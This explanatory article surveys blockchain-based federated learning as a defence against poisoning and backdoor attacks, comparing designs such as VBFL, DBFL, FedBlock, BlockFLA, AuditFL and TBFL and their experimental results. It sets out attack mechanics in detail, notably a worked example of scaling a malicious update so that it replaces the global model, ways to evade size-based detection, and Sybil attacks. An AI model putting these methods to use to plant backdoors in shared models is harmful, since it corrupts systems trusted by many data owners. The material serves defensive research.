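# Blockchain-based federated learning against poisoning and backdoor attacks: mechanisms and evidence

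## Federated learning, backdoors and blockchains: the background

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the updated model to a central server, which averages the results. Blockchain-based federated learning moves some or all of the server's work to a blockchain, a record that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by agreement. Researchers have proposed such systems since 2018, at first to end the dependence on a single server and later also to resist participants who sabotage the training. These systems usually combine a blockchain with a method for filtering out bad contributions, and they are hard to evaluate largely because it is hard to tell which of the two produced a given result.

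### One round of training

The method and its name come from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had mobile phones in mind, whose owners' photographs and typing are useful for training but too private to collect. Each participating device or institution is a client. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, meaning the shared set of parameters. Each chosen client trains that model further on its own data by ordinary gradient descent, often for several passes, and returns the new parameters. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

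$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total over the clients taking part. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. The same rule has a second form that makes attacks easier to follow, with the old model on one side and the clients' changes to it on the other:

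$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right)$$

A client's update can mean either its new parameters or the difference between the new and old parameters, since anyone with the old model can compute one from the other.

Federated averaging relies on all the clients in a round starting from the same global model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two digit-recognition neural networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting model performed badly. Averaging produced a model better than either network when both had started from the same parameters and then trained on different small samples.

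Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's examples look like a random draw from the whole pool. Real federated data are usually non-IID because clients differ in, for example, what they type. Honest clients therefore send different updates, sometimes widely different, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

McMahan and colleagues noted that clients still had to trust the server to some degree, and they left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. Most research on securing federated learning addresses one of these two problems.

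### Poisoning, and why backdoors are hard to see

Poisoning means corrupting the training from inside. An attacker who controls a client can change its training data, for example by giving images false labels, and then train normally on it (data poisoning). The attacker can also interfere with the training procedure or edit the trained parameters before sending them (model poisoning). Model poisoning gives the attacker more control, because the server cannot observe what happens on the client.

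Attackers also differ in what they want. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy for everyone, and a small share of devices can be enough to do it. In *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021), Chen, Asif and colleagues had 15% of devices add random noise to their models in a task of recognising handwritten digits. Their defended system reached 87% accuracy, 7.4 times that of plain federated averaging. The undefended model's accuracy was therefore about 12%, close to what guessing among ten digits would give. Anyone with a few test images would notice damage this severe.

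A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, illustrate it with traffic signs. The attacker pastes a small yellow square, the trigger, into the corner of some training images and labels them all "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any sign with the square as a speed limit. The trigger need not be an artificial mark. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers to label green cars or cars with racing stripes as birds, so unaltered photographs of such cars activate the backdoor. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *FedBlock*, also count untargeted attacks as backdoors. The narrower definition is more useful because backdoors and untargeted attacks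 call for different tests.

Backdoors are hard to detect for several reasons. They barely change accuracy on clean inputs, so routine testing misses them, and a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Because clients' data is non-IID, honest updates also differ from one another, which makes a malicious one harder to spot. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation to protect clients' privacy, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this helps the attacker, because the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender.

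Experimenters therefore report two numbers. Validation accuracy, which some papers call main-task accuracy, is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Backdoor accuracy, or attack success rate, is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants, so defenders want it to be low. Both are needed because a defence that discarded every update would keep backdoor accuracy low but leave the model useless.

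Backdoor accuracy can be misleading. A failed attack can score above zero, as in one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where it scored 10% because a tenth of the images really were birds, the attacker's target class. The score also depends on when it is measured. Honest clients keep training after an attack and gradually overwrite the backdoor, so backdoor accuracy may be low at the end of a run even if the backdoor worked for many rounds.

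### A worked example: multiplying an update by ten

Averaging itself offers a little protection, because one malicious client among many contributes only a small part of the result. The standard way for attackers to overcome this is a calculation that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement.

In an example with ten clients holding equal amounts of data, one of them an attacker, a single model parameter is currently 0.50. The model has nearly finished learning, so the nine honest clients return the parameter almost unchanged, at 0.50. The attacker has trained a backdoored model in which it is 0.80. If the attacker sends this value unchanged, the average is (9 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.53. The parameter has moved a tenth of the way to the attacker's value, and honest training in later rounds will soon pull it back.

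Now suppose the attacker multiplies the change by ten before sending it. The change was 0.30, so the attacker sends 0.50 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.50. The average becomes (9 × 0.50 + 3.50) / 10 = 0.80, which is the attacker's value. If the attacker does this for every parameter, the global model after the round is the backdoored model. When clients have unequal weights in the average, the attacker instead multiplies by the inverse of its own weight, $n/n_k$, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains.

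The example assumes that honest clients have almost stopped changing the model. If each of the nine had lowered the parameter by 0.02, the result would be 0.782 instead of 0.80, which is still close. Early in training, honest changes are larger, so the attacker's replacement of the model is less exact. Some attackers wait for this reason. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that inserts its backdoor only in late rounds, when honest updates have little effect.

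Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 100 clients with non-IID data and drew ten at random for each round. A single attacker took part in one round with a scaling factor of 100, because their averaging rule divided by all 100 clients rather than the ten selected. Backdoor accuracy immediately jumped to almost 100% and then declined slowly, while main-task accuracy did not suffer. Poisoned data without the scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. In a second task, predicting the next word in Reddit posts, 8 compromised clients out of about 80,000 achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning alone required 400.

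Scaling was less effective in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), where factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack's success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. The paper describes scaling the model's weights, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues scale the difference between the attacker's model and the global model. If that description is literal, it explains some of the lost accuracy. In the example above, sending 10 × 0.80 = 8.00 would give an average of 1.25, well past the attacker's target.

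Scaling also makes an update conspicuously large, so a server that can see individual updates can reject or shrink it. To counter this, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises updates the detector would find abnormal. They also found that a scaling factor well below the one needed to fully replace the global model still gave good backdoor accuracy. Defences based only on update size therefore offer limited protection.

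### What a blockchain provides

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the standard parts of a blockchain. The first is the hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash. Finding a second input with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so anyone who holds the hash of a model can check that a copy from elsewhere is the same model.

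Participants send transactions, which in federated learning may carry an update, a vote or a reward. The sender attaches a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Nodes, the computers that maintain the chain, gather transactions into blocks, and each block's header contains the hash of the previous header. Altering an old block changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the next block, so every node with a copy can detect the change.

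The nodes also need a consensus rule for deciding who adds the next block. In proof of work, nodes compete to find a number that brings the block's hash below a target, and the cost of the computing deters cheating. In proof of stake, a node's weight depends on a balance it has deposited or earned. If two nodes publish blocks at nearly the same time, the chain may fork, meaning that parts of the network hold different versions of it until the consensus rule settles which one survives. Many chains can also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain. The nodes execute these programs, so the result does not depend on any one machine.

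Anyone may publish blocks on a permissionless chain such as Bitcoin's. A permissioned chain, which a group of hospitals might set up, admits only participants that some authority has approved. Permissioned chains usually run faster, according to *On the Origins and Variations of Blockchain Technologies* (2018), because they have fewer nodes and can use quicker agreement protocols than proof of work. On a permissionless chain, one person can also generate any number of key pairs and pose as many participants. This is called a Sybil attack, and it weakens defences that rely on counting participants.

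Nodes on an ordinary blockchain treat a transaction as valid if it has the right format and a genuine signature. A backdoored update from a registered client has both, so the chain will preserve it, unaltered and correctly attributed, like any other update.

### Two threats, and which of them a ledger addresses

Federated learning is vulnerable to a dishonest or failing server and to dishonest clients. *Securing federated learning with blockchain* (Qammar, Karim and colleagues, 2022) lists server crashes and intruders who make the server send out a false global model among the ways a single server endangers the whole system. A ledger addresses the server threat directly. Once the updates are on a shared record, a smart contract can average them, or each client can compute the same average independently.

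Nguyen and colleagues write that replacing the server with a smart contract eliminates the risk of server attacks. This is true only while the chain's consensus holds, which generally requires that attackers not control most of the nodes or most of the stake. The ledger must also actually replace the server. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, describe a family of designs in which a central aggregator still does the averaging while the chain keeps an audit trail, and they note that these designs still have a single point of failure.

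Blockchains offer less protection against dishonest clients. Li, Qin and Luo (2023), in *A Blockchain-Based Federated-Learning Framework for Defense against Backdoor Attacks*, state that blockchains cannot identify backdoor attacks or reduce their effect, so they add separate defences. The worked example shows why, since a smart contract that computes a plain average would produce the same 0.80 as the server. Qammar and colleagues are more optimistic and count malicious updates among the problems that blockchain integration can solve, but a record of who sent each update helps against poisoning only after something else has identified the poisoned one.

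*Lightweight ECC-Based Self-Healing Federated Learning Framework for Secure IIoT Networks*, from November 2025, compares several systems under simulated poisoning. Two that relied on secure hardware or on contract-based validation reached 65–68% accuracy. The paper's own design, which also screens updates for similarity and can roll the model back, kept at least 85% when half the clients were malicious. These results deserve some caution because the paper tests its own design against rivals, and the comparison does not isolate the ledger's effect.

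Li, Lan and colleagues observe that existing backdoor defences generally assume the server is trustworthy and rely on it to filter updates. Without that server, someone else has to inspect the updates, and those inspectors may be dishonest.

### From BlockFL to designs with defences

This line of work begins with *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning* (2018), in which Kim, Park and colleagues proposed BlockFL for wireless devices. They criticized ordinary federated learning for depending on one server and for not rewarding clients that contributed a lot of data. In BlockFL, each device sends its update to a randomly chosen miner, a node that assembles blocks. The miners exchange the updates and compete by proof of work, and every device receives the winner's block, which contains all the updates. Each device then calculates the global model itself. Devices earn rewards in proportion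 to the number of examples they trained on.

Those rewards gave devices a reason to overstate how many examples they had trained on, and BlockFL's one check on updates addresses this. Miners compare the number of examples a device claims with the time its computation took, relying on protected hardware to keep the timing accurate. A client that trains a backdoor on as many examples as it claims passes the check. The experiments examined delay and miner failures. In one, random noise corrupted each miner's collected updates with a probability of 5%. BlockFL is evidence that a chain can replace the server, but Kim and colleagues did not test malicious clients, so their results don't show whether it resists poisoning.

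Later designs kept the blockchain and added ways to deal with bad updates. *BlockFLA* (2020) joins a public chain to a private one and penalises clients responsible for backdoors, in the hope of deterring them, but it leaves a detection algorithm for one of its two aggregation methods to future work. In VBFL (2021), by Chen and colleagues, other devices vote on each update before it can enter the model, and devices that behave well accumulate stake. Its main test used noisy updates, which are a form of untargeted poisoning. DBFL (2023), by Li, Qin and Luo, targets backdoors specifically and changes the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the updates. FedBlock (2024) averages the updates and tracks trust in a smart contract that can run on existing blockchains.

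Research continues on both defences and attacks. *PoCQ* (June 2026) is designed to counter poisoning by colluding clients, and it still cites BlockFL. *SoK* (November 2026), a systematisation, covers distributed backdoors, in which several malicious clients each train on one fragment of a trigger and the complete trigger appears only when the attacker uses it.

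## How a training round runs on a ledger

In BlockFL (2018), every device downloads a block of updates and computes the global model itself. VBFL and DBFL do the same, each on its own purpose-built chain. In FedBlock, a smart contract on an existing chain computes the model, while BlockFLA divides the work between a private chain and a public one. The layout determines what the chain stores, who computes the global model, and how much someone reading the chain later can check.

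### VBFL: blocks that hold updates and votes

At the start of every round, VBFL randomly assigns each device one of three roles. Workers train the model, validators vote on the workers' updates, and miners gather the votes into blocks. Because the roles change each round, every device's data eventually gets used, and a malicious device is unlikely to be a miner many times in a row.

Chen and colleagues explain the messages with an example of two workers, three validators and two miners. The table follows one round of this example, assuming that each validator reports to a single miner.

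| Step | Sender and receiver | Content | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each worker to one validator | Its update and the reward it expects, signed | 2 |
| 2 | That validator to the other two | The worker's signed message | 4 |
| 3 | Each validator to its miner | The worker's message with a vote on it, signed | 6 |
| 4 | Each miner to the other | The validators' messages | 6 |
| 5 | Each miner to the other | Its candidate block | 2 |
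| 6 | Miners to workers and validators | The winning block | 5 |

After step 2, every validator has both updates and can vote on them. In the example, two validators approve the first worker's update and one rejects it, while all three reject the second worker's. After step 4, both miners have all six votes. Each miner counts them and builds a candidate block containing the updates, the vote counts and the expected rewards. It then hashes the block and signs the hash, without solving the computationally intensive puzzle used in proof of work. Both miners accept the block of whichever miner has more stake, which in this example is the second miner.

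All seven devices add this block to their copies of the chain. Each then averages the same updates, those with at least as many votes for as against, so only the first worker's update enters the new global model. Each device also uses the rewards in the block to adjust its record of every device's stake, and the second worker earns nothing.

If every message arrives, the two candidate blocks differ only in their signatures. If messages are delayed, one miner may count votes that never reached the other. Devices working from different blocks could then end up with different models, which settling on one block prevents.

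Anyone with a copy of the chain can repeat the averaging for any round, because the block contains all the inputs. They can also see how the vote went, but they can't check whether the validators judged correctly, because each validator judges an update partly by training a model on its own private data, which never reaches the chain.

Chen and colleagues also ran VBFL without attackers and with validators set to approve everything, leaving only the chain and the changing roles. They emulated 20 devices on one virtual machine, with 12 workers, five validators and three miners in each round. Over 100 rounds, accuracy was almost the same as in plain federated averaging with all 20 devices training, so VBFL's advantage under attack most likely came from the voting rather than the ledger.

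### DBFL: every participant trains and aggregates

*A Blockchain-Based Federated-Learning Framework for Defense against Backdoor Attacks*, by Li, Qin and Luo, describes a system in which all participants train and aggregate, and a randomly chosen few also mine. The system has no validators.

A DBFL round begins with the block from the previous round. Each participant checks the block, adds it to its copy of the chain and calculates the global model from the block's updates. It trains that model on its own data and adds random noise to the result, since everyone on the chain will be able to read it. It then signs the noisy update and sends it to a miner, along with the reward it expects. The miners exchange the correctly signed updates, and each packs them into a candidate block with the rewards. The block from the miner with the highest score, which combines model accuracy and past stake,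 becomes the official one.

Nobody votes on updates, so a backdoored update with a valid signature goes into the block with the rest. Participants defend against it afterwards, when they aggregate the updates. All of them must use the robust learning rate (RLR), which reverses the step on parameters where too few updates agree on the direction.

Participants may choose the rule they combine with RLR. In the experiments, some used averaging and others used the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter. If three updates have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for one parameter, then, leaving RLR aside, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0.2. Two honest participants can therefore read the same block and calculate different global models. This weakens the usual assumption of federated averaging that all clients start a round from the same model.

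Letting each participant choose an aggregation rule also complicates later checks. A reader can repeat the calculation exactly under either rule, because the chain stores the same noisy updates that participants aggregated. But the block holds updates and rewards and doesn't record which rule each participant chose, so the reader cannot tell which model a given participant trained.

In their backdoor experiments, Li, Qin and Luo simulated ten participants, two of them miners, and kept every node online. They treated the blockchain as trusted and ignored attacks on it. Their results are therefore evidence about the aggregation rule and the noise, but provide little evidence about how the ledger would perform under attack.

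### FedBlock: a contract that aggregates a queue

Nguyen and colleagues object that DBFL requires a new blockchain network, which is hard to build and unlikely to be widely adopted. Their own contract could run on an existing chain such as Ethereum.

A client trains on its own machine and submits its model by calling a contract function. The client must also host a downloadable copy off the chain, and the contract stores the copy's hash. The contract puts each submitted model in a queue. When the queue holds *K* models, the contract combines them into a new global model, empties the queue and announces the result. In the experiments, *K* was 30, from a pool of 200 clients on one dataset and 3,383 on another.

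Clients download the new global model from off-chain storage too, and check it against a hash in the contract. Smart contracts cannot upload files to outside addresses, so a working system would need another program to save the model there, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the contract as doing this itself. Clients would at least be able to use the hash to detect whether that program had altered the model.

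Other participants, called verifiers, download the clients' off-chain copies and give each client a score of 0 (malicious), ½ (unsure) or 1 (benign). The contract averages a client's scores over time into a trust score, $S_i$, and uses it to weight the client's model:

$$w = \frac{\sum_i S_i\, n_i\, w_i}{\sum_i S_i\, n_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the model from client $i$, $n_i$ is the size of its dataset, and the sums run over the models in the queue. In the earlier example, nine honest clients returned 0.50 for a parameter and an attacker sent 3.50, which moved the average to 0.80. If the attacker's trust score is ½ and the others' are 1, the result is (9 × 0.50 + ½ × 3.50) / 9.5, or about 0.66. If the attacker's score is 0, the parameter stays at 0.50.

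Clients, verifiers and the contract work asynchronously. When the queue is full, the contract aggregates the models using the trust scores it has at that moment. Every client starts with a score of 1, so a new attacker's model counts in full if the queue fills before any verifier has scored it.

The contract's code is public, so anyone who has the *K* models and the trust scores from that moment can repeat the calculation. The models may be hard to find once the contract has emptied the queue, because anyone repeating the calculation then needs either the old transactions that carried them or the off-chain copies, stored wherever each client chose.

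Submitting whole models to a contract may also be impractical. Rangwala and colleagues put the size of a common image model with 25 million parameters at about 100 megabytes, while public chains generally limit a transaction to hundreds of kilobytes. Nguyen and colleagues left building a prototype on a real blockchain to future work, so their experiments measured how well the scoring detects attackers but did not test whether a contract can handle the models.

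### BlockFLA: a private chain and a public chain

*BlockFLA* combines two chains because a public chain is slow and exposes its contents to everyone, while outsiders cannot inspect a private one. Its private chain, built with Hyperledger Fabric, replaces the aggregation server. A contract on the public chain (an Ethereum test network in the experiments) holds the workers' deposits and hashes of the updates.

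After training, a worker uploads its update to the private chain in batches. It also publishes the update's hash on the public chain and saves a copy of the update to a log in cloud storage. A contract on the private chain checks the upload's size and type and the sender's credentials. Once every worker has submitted, the contract aggregates the updates and returns the result for the next round.

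An outsider reading the public chain sees one hash per worker per round. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the updates, but they commit each worker to what it sent. In a dispute, an investigator can take the original update from the private chain and compare its hash with the public one. A match shows that the worker committed to that update at the time. An investigator with access to the logs can also replay the training round by round to look for when a backdoor appeared.

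Outsiders still cannot check the aggregation, because they can see hashes of the workers' updates on the public contract but not the updates themselves. They have to rely on the private chain, where BlockFLA's security analysis assumes that at least 51% of participants are honest. In the implementation, a single organisation controlled membership and issued all the certificates. This makes the public hashes especially useful, because the organisation could not change an old update without creating a mismatch.

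### Keeping the models off the chain

VBFL and DBFL put whole updates into blocks, which is now unusual. Mantegazine, Leidemer and Geyer (2026), in *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces*, report that nearly all blockchain-based systems store the models off the chain and record only references to them. Many use IPFS, a peer-to-peer file network that derives a file's address from its hash, so anyone who downloads a file can check that it matches the reference on the chain.

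Mantegazine and colleagues built a marketplace in which a client hires others to train a model. The client's server uploads the global model to IPFS and records its hash in a contract. A trainer downloads the model, trains it, uploads an update and records the update's identifier. The contract immediately pays the trainer and announces the update. The server downloads the update and adds it to the average only after that. Because the contract pays on receiving the identifier, before anyone has examined the file, a trainer who submits a backdoored model receives the same payment as an honest one.

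*Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes a system that stores a 32-byte hash of each update on the chain and presents this as full auditability. The system can also automatically delete old rounds from its off-chain storage to save space. After that, the chain still shows who submitted an update and when, but nobody can examine the update unless another copy survives, because a hash can only be used to check a file, not to recover it.

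In *Blockchain-based Monitoring for Poison Attack Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2022), workers keep their own updates, encrypted with keys that no other node has. The ledger stores a Merkle root, a single hash that commits a worker to its whole set of updates. The worker hashes each update, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. With eight updates, the worker can later prove that any one of them belongs to the set by supplying that update and three other hashes. If it had hashed all eight updates joined together, it would have to supply all eight. With both methods, an inspector depends on the worker to keep its old updates and hand them over.

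### Repeating a round from the record

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes in detail how to check a round whose models are off the chain. A coordinator still collects and averages the updates, much like an ordinary server. The chain holds the task's rules, the identifiers of the updates and global models, and the payments.

An auditor reads the rules and the list of published updates from the chain, then downloads the updates that the coordinator included and checks their format. The auditor then repeats the aggregation and hashes the result. If the hash matches the identifier that the coordinator recorded, the coordinator averaged those updates correctly.

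The audit works only if the auditor reproduces the global model down to the last bit. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and therefore a different hash. AuditFL requires the coordinator to sort the updates by identifier so that the auditor can add them in the same order.

Some of the coordinator's decisions are harder to check. It scores each update to set the rewards, and an auditor can repeat the scoring only if the validation data or a fixed evaluation procedure is available. The coordinator may also leave out an honest update and blame a failed download. The chain records that a client published the update and that the coordinator omitted it, but not whether the file was available at the time. Balla and Lalis therefore claim only that their system makes misconduct detectable, not that it prevents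 it.

A test with 50 clients also made the files for up to half of the updates unavailable to the coordinator during a round. Every round still finished, and final accuracy changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. If a file disappears after the round, the model is unaffected, but an auditor can no longer repeat that round.

### What an immutable record preserves

A permanent record protects an update from changes after it is submitted. If the winning miner in the VBFL example later replaced the first worker's update, the broken hash link would reveal the change, and the other six devices would still hold the original. If the updates are available, people can also use the record to catch an incorrect aggregation by repeating it.

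Both safeguards work the same way whether or not an update is poisoned. Nodes that include a poisoned update in the average all get the same result, so their agreement confirms only that the arithmetic is correct, and the backdoor enters every copy of the global model.

Experiments with honest clients suggest that a ledger does not change what the model learns. Balla and Lalis compared AuditFL with ordinary federated learning on handwritten digits, using up to 200 clients. Accuracy was identical in every run without injected failures, because both systems averaged the same updates by the same rule. Mantegazine and colleagues tested training with a blockchain and IPFS, with a blockchain alone and with neither, and final accuracy was between 98.82% and 98.85% in all three cases. Systems that match ordinary averaging this closely should also share its weakness to poisoning. Balla and Lalis acknowledge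 that malicious updates can still affect their model, and leave the defence to the coordinator's aggregation rule.

Keeping a poisoned update on the chain lets investigators trace it to the account that sent it, but it also keeps the harmful material there. *Redactable Blockchains* (2025) treats this as a defect of ordinary chains and recommends ones that allow controlled changes to old records. Such a change would remove the update from the record but not its influence on the global model, since later rounds have already built on it. It would also require trusting whoever can edit the chain. When updates are stored off the chain, whoever stores them can delete the file without editing the chain, but investigators then lose the evidence.

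## Digital signatures and the admission of participants

A ledger can show who sent a poisoned update only if nobody can send updates in another client's name. Digital signatures prevent this by tying each update to a key, but linking that key to a particular device or institution requires a separate admission procedure.

### Signing and checking an update

In VBFL and DBFL, a device's public key is also its identity. Sending a signed update takes five steps:

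1. The client generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes.
2. After training, the client hashes its message, which contains the update and the reward it expects.
3. It computes a signature from the hash and the private key, then sends the message and the signature together.
4. The receiver hashes the message it received and runs a verification function on that hash, the signature and the sender's public key. The result is "valid" only if the holder of the matching private key signed that same hash.
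5. If the check fails, the receiver drops the message. A VBFL validator does not vote on the update, and a DBFL miner does not pass it on to the other miners.

*PQS-BFL* (Commey and Crosby, 2025) gives the standard security requirement for a signature scheme. An attacker who can obtain a client's valid signatures on any messages the attacker chooses must still have only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a new message.

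### Which attacks the check stops

Suppose an honest client sends 0.50 for the parameter in the earlier example, and someone on the network changes it to 3.50. The hash the receiver computes no longer matches the one the client signed, so the check fails. Someone who sends a new message containing 3.50 in the client's name also fails, because they don't have the client's private key to sign it.

Signature checks also protect votes in VBFL, where miners verify a validator's signature before counting its vote. Chen and colleagues consider a malicious miner that fills its block with false voting results and forged validator signatures. Other devices can detect the forgery if the block includes the validators' signed messages as well as the totals, but they cannot detect that the miner left out a genuine vote, because a missing message has no signature to check.

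Preventing replay takes an extra precaution. An attacker can copy a genuine signed update from round 3 and resend it in round 40, when it would pull the model back towards an earlier state. The signature is still valid because the message has not changed, and the security requirement above covers only new messages. If the client includes the round number in what it signs, the receiver can reject the copy as out of date. The published descriptions of VBFL and DBFL list only the update and the expected reward in a client's message. In PQS-BFL, the client signs only the hash of its model, so protection against replay has to come from the chain. Ethereum provides some, because each account numbers its transactions and nodes reject an exact copy of an old one.

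Signatures do not protect against a malicious client, because a poisoned update signed by the client that made it passes signature verification. So does any false figure that a client reports about itself, such as the number of training examples that determines its reward in VBFL. Someone who steals an honest client's private key can also sign poisoned updates with it, and the ledger will then record the honest client as their author.

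### What the experiments tested

The VBFL and DBFL experiments provide no evidence about forged messages. Chen and colleagues treated signature verification as out of scope and assumed that all signatures were valid. In the instructions for the published code, *VBFL*, a sample command for the test with three malicious devices out of 20 turns signature checking off. According to the instructions, the simulation has no way to tamper with signatures, so checking them would only slow it down.

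This is a reasonable shortcut for an experiment about voting. The simulated attackers added noise to their own models, so their signatures would have been genuine. Signatures therefore did not contribute to VBFL's accuracy under attack, and running times measured with this command exclude the time needed to check them.

Li, Qin and Luo state that DBFL implements signature verification, and its miners earn a reward for each signature they verify. The experiments measured test error, backdoor accuracy and the growth of stakes, but none involved a forged signature. In the main backdoor test, the attacker was one of the ten participants, so its updates would have passed signature verification.

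### Sybil attacks

A Sybil attack takes almost no computing time to set up. Generating a key pair took about 0.15 milliseconds on Commey and Crosby's desktop computer, so a single machine could create more than 6,000 identities a second. If a network accepts any key, all of these identities can send correctly signed updates.

When the nine honest clients each send 0.50, an attacker who joins once and sends 0.80, without scaling, moves the average to 0.53 and leaves the median at 0.50. If the attacker joins under ten keys instead, the average becomes (9 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.80) / 19, or about 0.66. The median can resist a minority of bad updates, but here it becomes 0.80 because the single attacker now sends ten of the 19 values.

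Sybils can also vote as validators. VBFL accepts an update when the vote is tied, so an attacker who controls half of a round's validators can get any update accepted.

Penalties are also weaker if anyone can join, because an attacker can abandon a discredited key and return with a new one. In VBFL, devices blacklist a worker after validators vote against it in a set number of consecutive rounds, six in the experiments. FedBlock lowers the trust score of a client that verifiers judge malicious, but every new client starts with full trust.

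### Admitting known participants

The usual remedy is a permissioned chain. Li, Qin and Luo describe DBFL's chain as permissioned but do not explain how participants are admitted. VBFL's sample command simulates a permissioned chain by giving every device a list of all the others. Without that setting, a new device registers with a randomly chosen device and copies its list of peers. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier permissioned design for its effect on participants' anonymity, but their own main test used a fixed group of 20 devices and so could not include a Sybil attack.

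*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested how much an admission check protects the model. In its design, TBFL, an authority such as a licensing board or health ministry examines each hospital's documents. The authority then signs a credential that links the hospital's ledger address to an issue date and an expiry date. A smart contract checks the signature and both dates before it authorises the address.

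Old credentials stay visible on the ledger, so if the contract did not check issue dates, a hospital that had lost its authorisation could regain it by resubmitting its old credential. The contract therefore accepts only a credential issued after the hospital's last accepted credential and after any revocation.

In each training round, a hospital records the hash of its update through the contract, which rejects unauthorised addresses. The hospital sends the update itself to an aggregator, a central server that includes it in the new model only if it matches the recorded hash. This design excludes Sybils if four assumptions hold:

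- The authority is honest and keeps its key safe.
- The signatures and hashes are secure.
- The ledger works correctly.
- The aggregator follows the rules.

Tertulino and colleagues tested forgeries by submitting credentials that were signed with the wrong key, belonged to another hospital, had expired or had been revoked by the authority. They also replaced an update after the hospital had recorded its hash, and attributed updates to the wrong sender. The contract or the aggregator rejected every attempt. In October 2026, the contracts also rejected all the attacks tried on two public test networks.

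### The model under a Sybil attack

To measure the effect on training, Tertulino and colleagues used 546,028 hospital admissions from one hospital system, of which 2.16% ended in death. They split these among ten simulated hospitals with different numbers of patients and different death rates, and trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die. Sybils joined from the tenth of 50 rounds. In one version of the attack, each Sybil trained on real records with the labels reversed, so that its updates were similar in size to honest ones. These runs used a simpler contract, in which the authority itself adds approved addresses to a list.

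The table shows the AUC after the last round, averaged over three runs. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Defence | 5 Sybils, 10 hospitals | 10 Sybils, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
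| Admission check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median worked while Sybils were a minority of the participants and failed once they made up half. The AUC was then 0.186, far worse than guessing, because the model had learned the reversed labels.

FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose past updates resemble each other, withstood both attacks in the table. It failed in another test, where five Sybils sent random values and each added its own noise. The Sybils' updates were then less alike than the honest hospitals', so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. By round 26 the Sybils had all the weight, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

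With the admission check, the AUC stayed close to its level without an attack, even when 15 Sybils outnumbered the ten hospitals. Across these runs, the contract rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register. As Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge, this result follows from the design, because an update that never reaches the average cannot affect it. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the software enforces the admission rule.

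The admission check did not protect against attacks by admitted hospitals. Under plain averaging, the AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its own labels, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Taking the median of the admitted updates instead kept the AUC at about 0.89 in both cases and when up to 15 Sybils tried to join. The two defenses complement each other because the median works only with an honest majority, and the check stops an attacker from outnumbering the real hospitals with invented ones. Tertulino and colleagues did not test backdoors, so these results do not show that the combination would resist them.

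### What the ledger adds to admission

An aggregator can exclude Sybils without a ledger. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the same authority could issue ordinary digital certificates, and the aggregator could refuse any client without one. This would exclude Sybils just as well, with almost no overhead.

With certificates, the aggregator's operator decides whom to admit and keeps the only record of those decisions. With TBFL, every node runs the admission rule, any member can inspect the authorisations and revocations, and several aggregators can share one list of members. These advantages matter to hospitals that do not want to trust a single operator, although they still have to trust the aggregator to combine exactly the updates that the contract admitted.

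They also have to trust the authority, since a careless or corrupt one could issue credentials to hospitals that do not exist. The ledger would make those authorisations public but would not prevent them. This approach suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. It would be harder to apply to phones, whose owners have no comparable licence and may want to stay anonymous.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

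Most blockchains use signature schemes that a large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could calculate private keys from public ones and sign updates as any client. In TBFL, the attacker could also forge the authority's credentials and admit any number of Sybils.

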